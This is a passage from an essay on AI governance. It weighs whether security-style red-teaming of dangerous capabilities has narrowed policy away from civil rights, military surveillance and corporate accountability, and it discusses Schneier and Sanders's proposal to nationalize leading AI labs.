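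Some security technologists are among the critics. Heidy Khlaaf, who had led AI assurance work at the security company Trail of Bits, wrote *Mind the Gap* (2024) with Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal. They argued that fear of AI-made weapons of mass destruction had displaced discussion of the AI systems that armies already use to watch people and choose targets. In their view, the security frame leaves out how a government's own forces use AI, which is part of national defence.

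Kyle and Hogarth defended the narrower focus as a way to protect the public from the most serious dangers. It is also practical, because experts can test whether a model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, and people of nearly any politics want the answer to be no. CSET saw value in much broader testing but thought that rules about particular harms, such as sexual images of children, might be easier to pass than general ones.

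Events in the United States support the claim about political backing. Trump revoked Biden's order, but his officials kept the government's testing unit, renegotiated its agreements with companies and obtained an accord that covers cyberattacks and biological threats. The federal government did not revive the provisions on civil rights and workers in any comparable way. A defender of security language can fairly say that it saved something that would otherwise have disappeared. A critic can answer that it made the rest easier to discard, because a government could point to its work on weapons and hacking and still say it took AI safety seriously.

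The narrowing is hard to blame on security methods themselves. Schneier asked for public-interest technologists to work on fairness as well as hacking, Twitter paid a bounty for evidence of bias, and Biden's order applied the term "red-teaming" to tests for discrimination. Geiger and Chopra asked agencies to distinguish security tests from other tests, but also to protect the people who did either kind. Elected governments later chose which kinds of tests to pay for.

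But the critics have a point, because threat models are usually designed to protect whoever owns the system. Suppose a warehouse company uses AI to time its workers' every movement. A red team hired by the company would check whether a thief could steal the recordings or a worker could fool the cameras. It would have no reason to report that the workers object to being timed, because its threat model treats them as possible attackers and the company as the party to protect. Security practitioners can reverse these roles, as they did in the Crypto Wars when they treated the government's access as the danger, but they seldom do so when the company or the government is paying them.

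Accountability is the harder part of the dispute because it concerns who gives the orders, and Schneier has steadily turned towards this question. In 2023 he and the data scientist Nathan Sanders proposed a publicly run language model as an alternative to those of the large companies. In August 2026 they went further in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, arguing that both companies had promised to develop AI for humanity but then followed the same commercial incentives as everyone else. They proposed that if investors abandon the companies, the government should take them over, run their research as national laboratories under congressional supervision, and run their computing as a public utility.

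The proposal addresses a complaint that audits cannot, because an auditor checks whether a company follows its own rules and has no say over the company's purpose. But it requires a government that the public can trust with the models. The civic technologists who described their first year under Trump reported pressure to combine government data and use it for surveillance. A state that owned the leading laboratories would have far better tools for this, and its security technologists would need the freedom to treat their own employer as a possible attacker.
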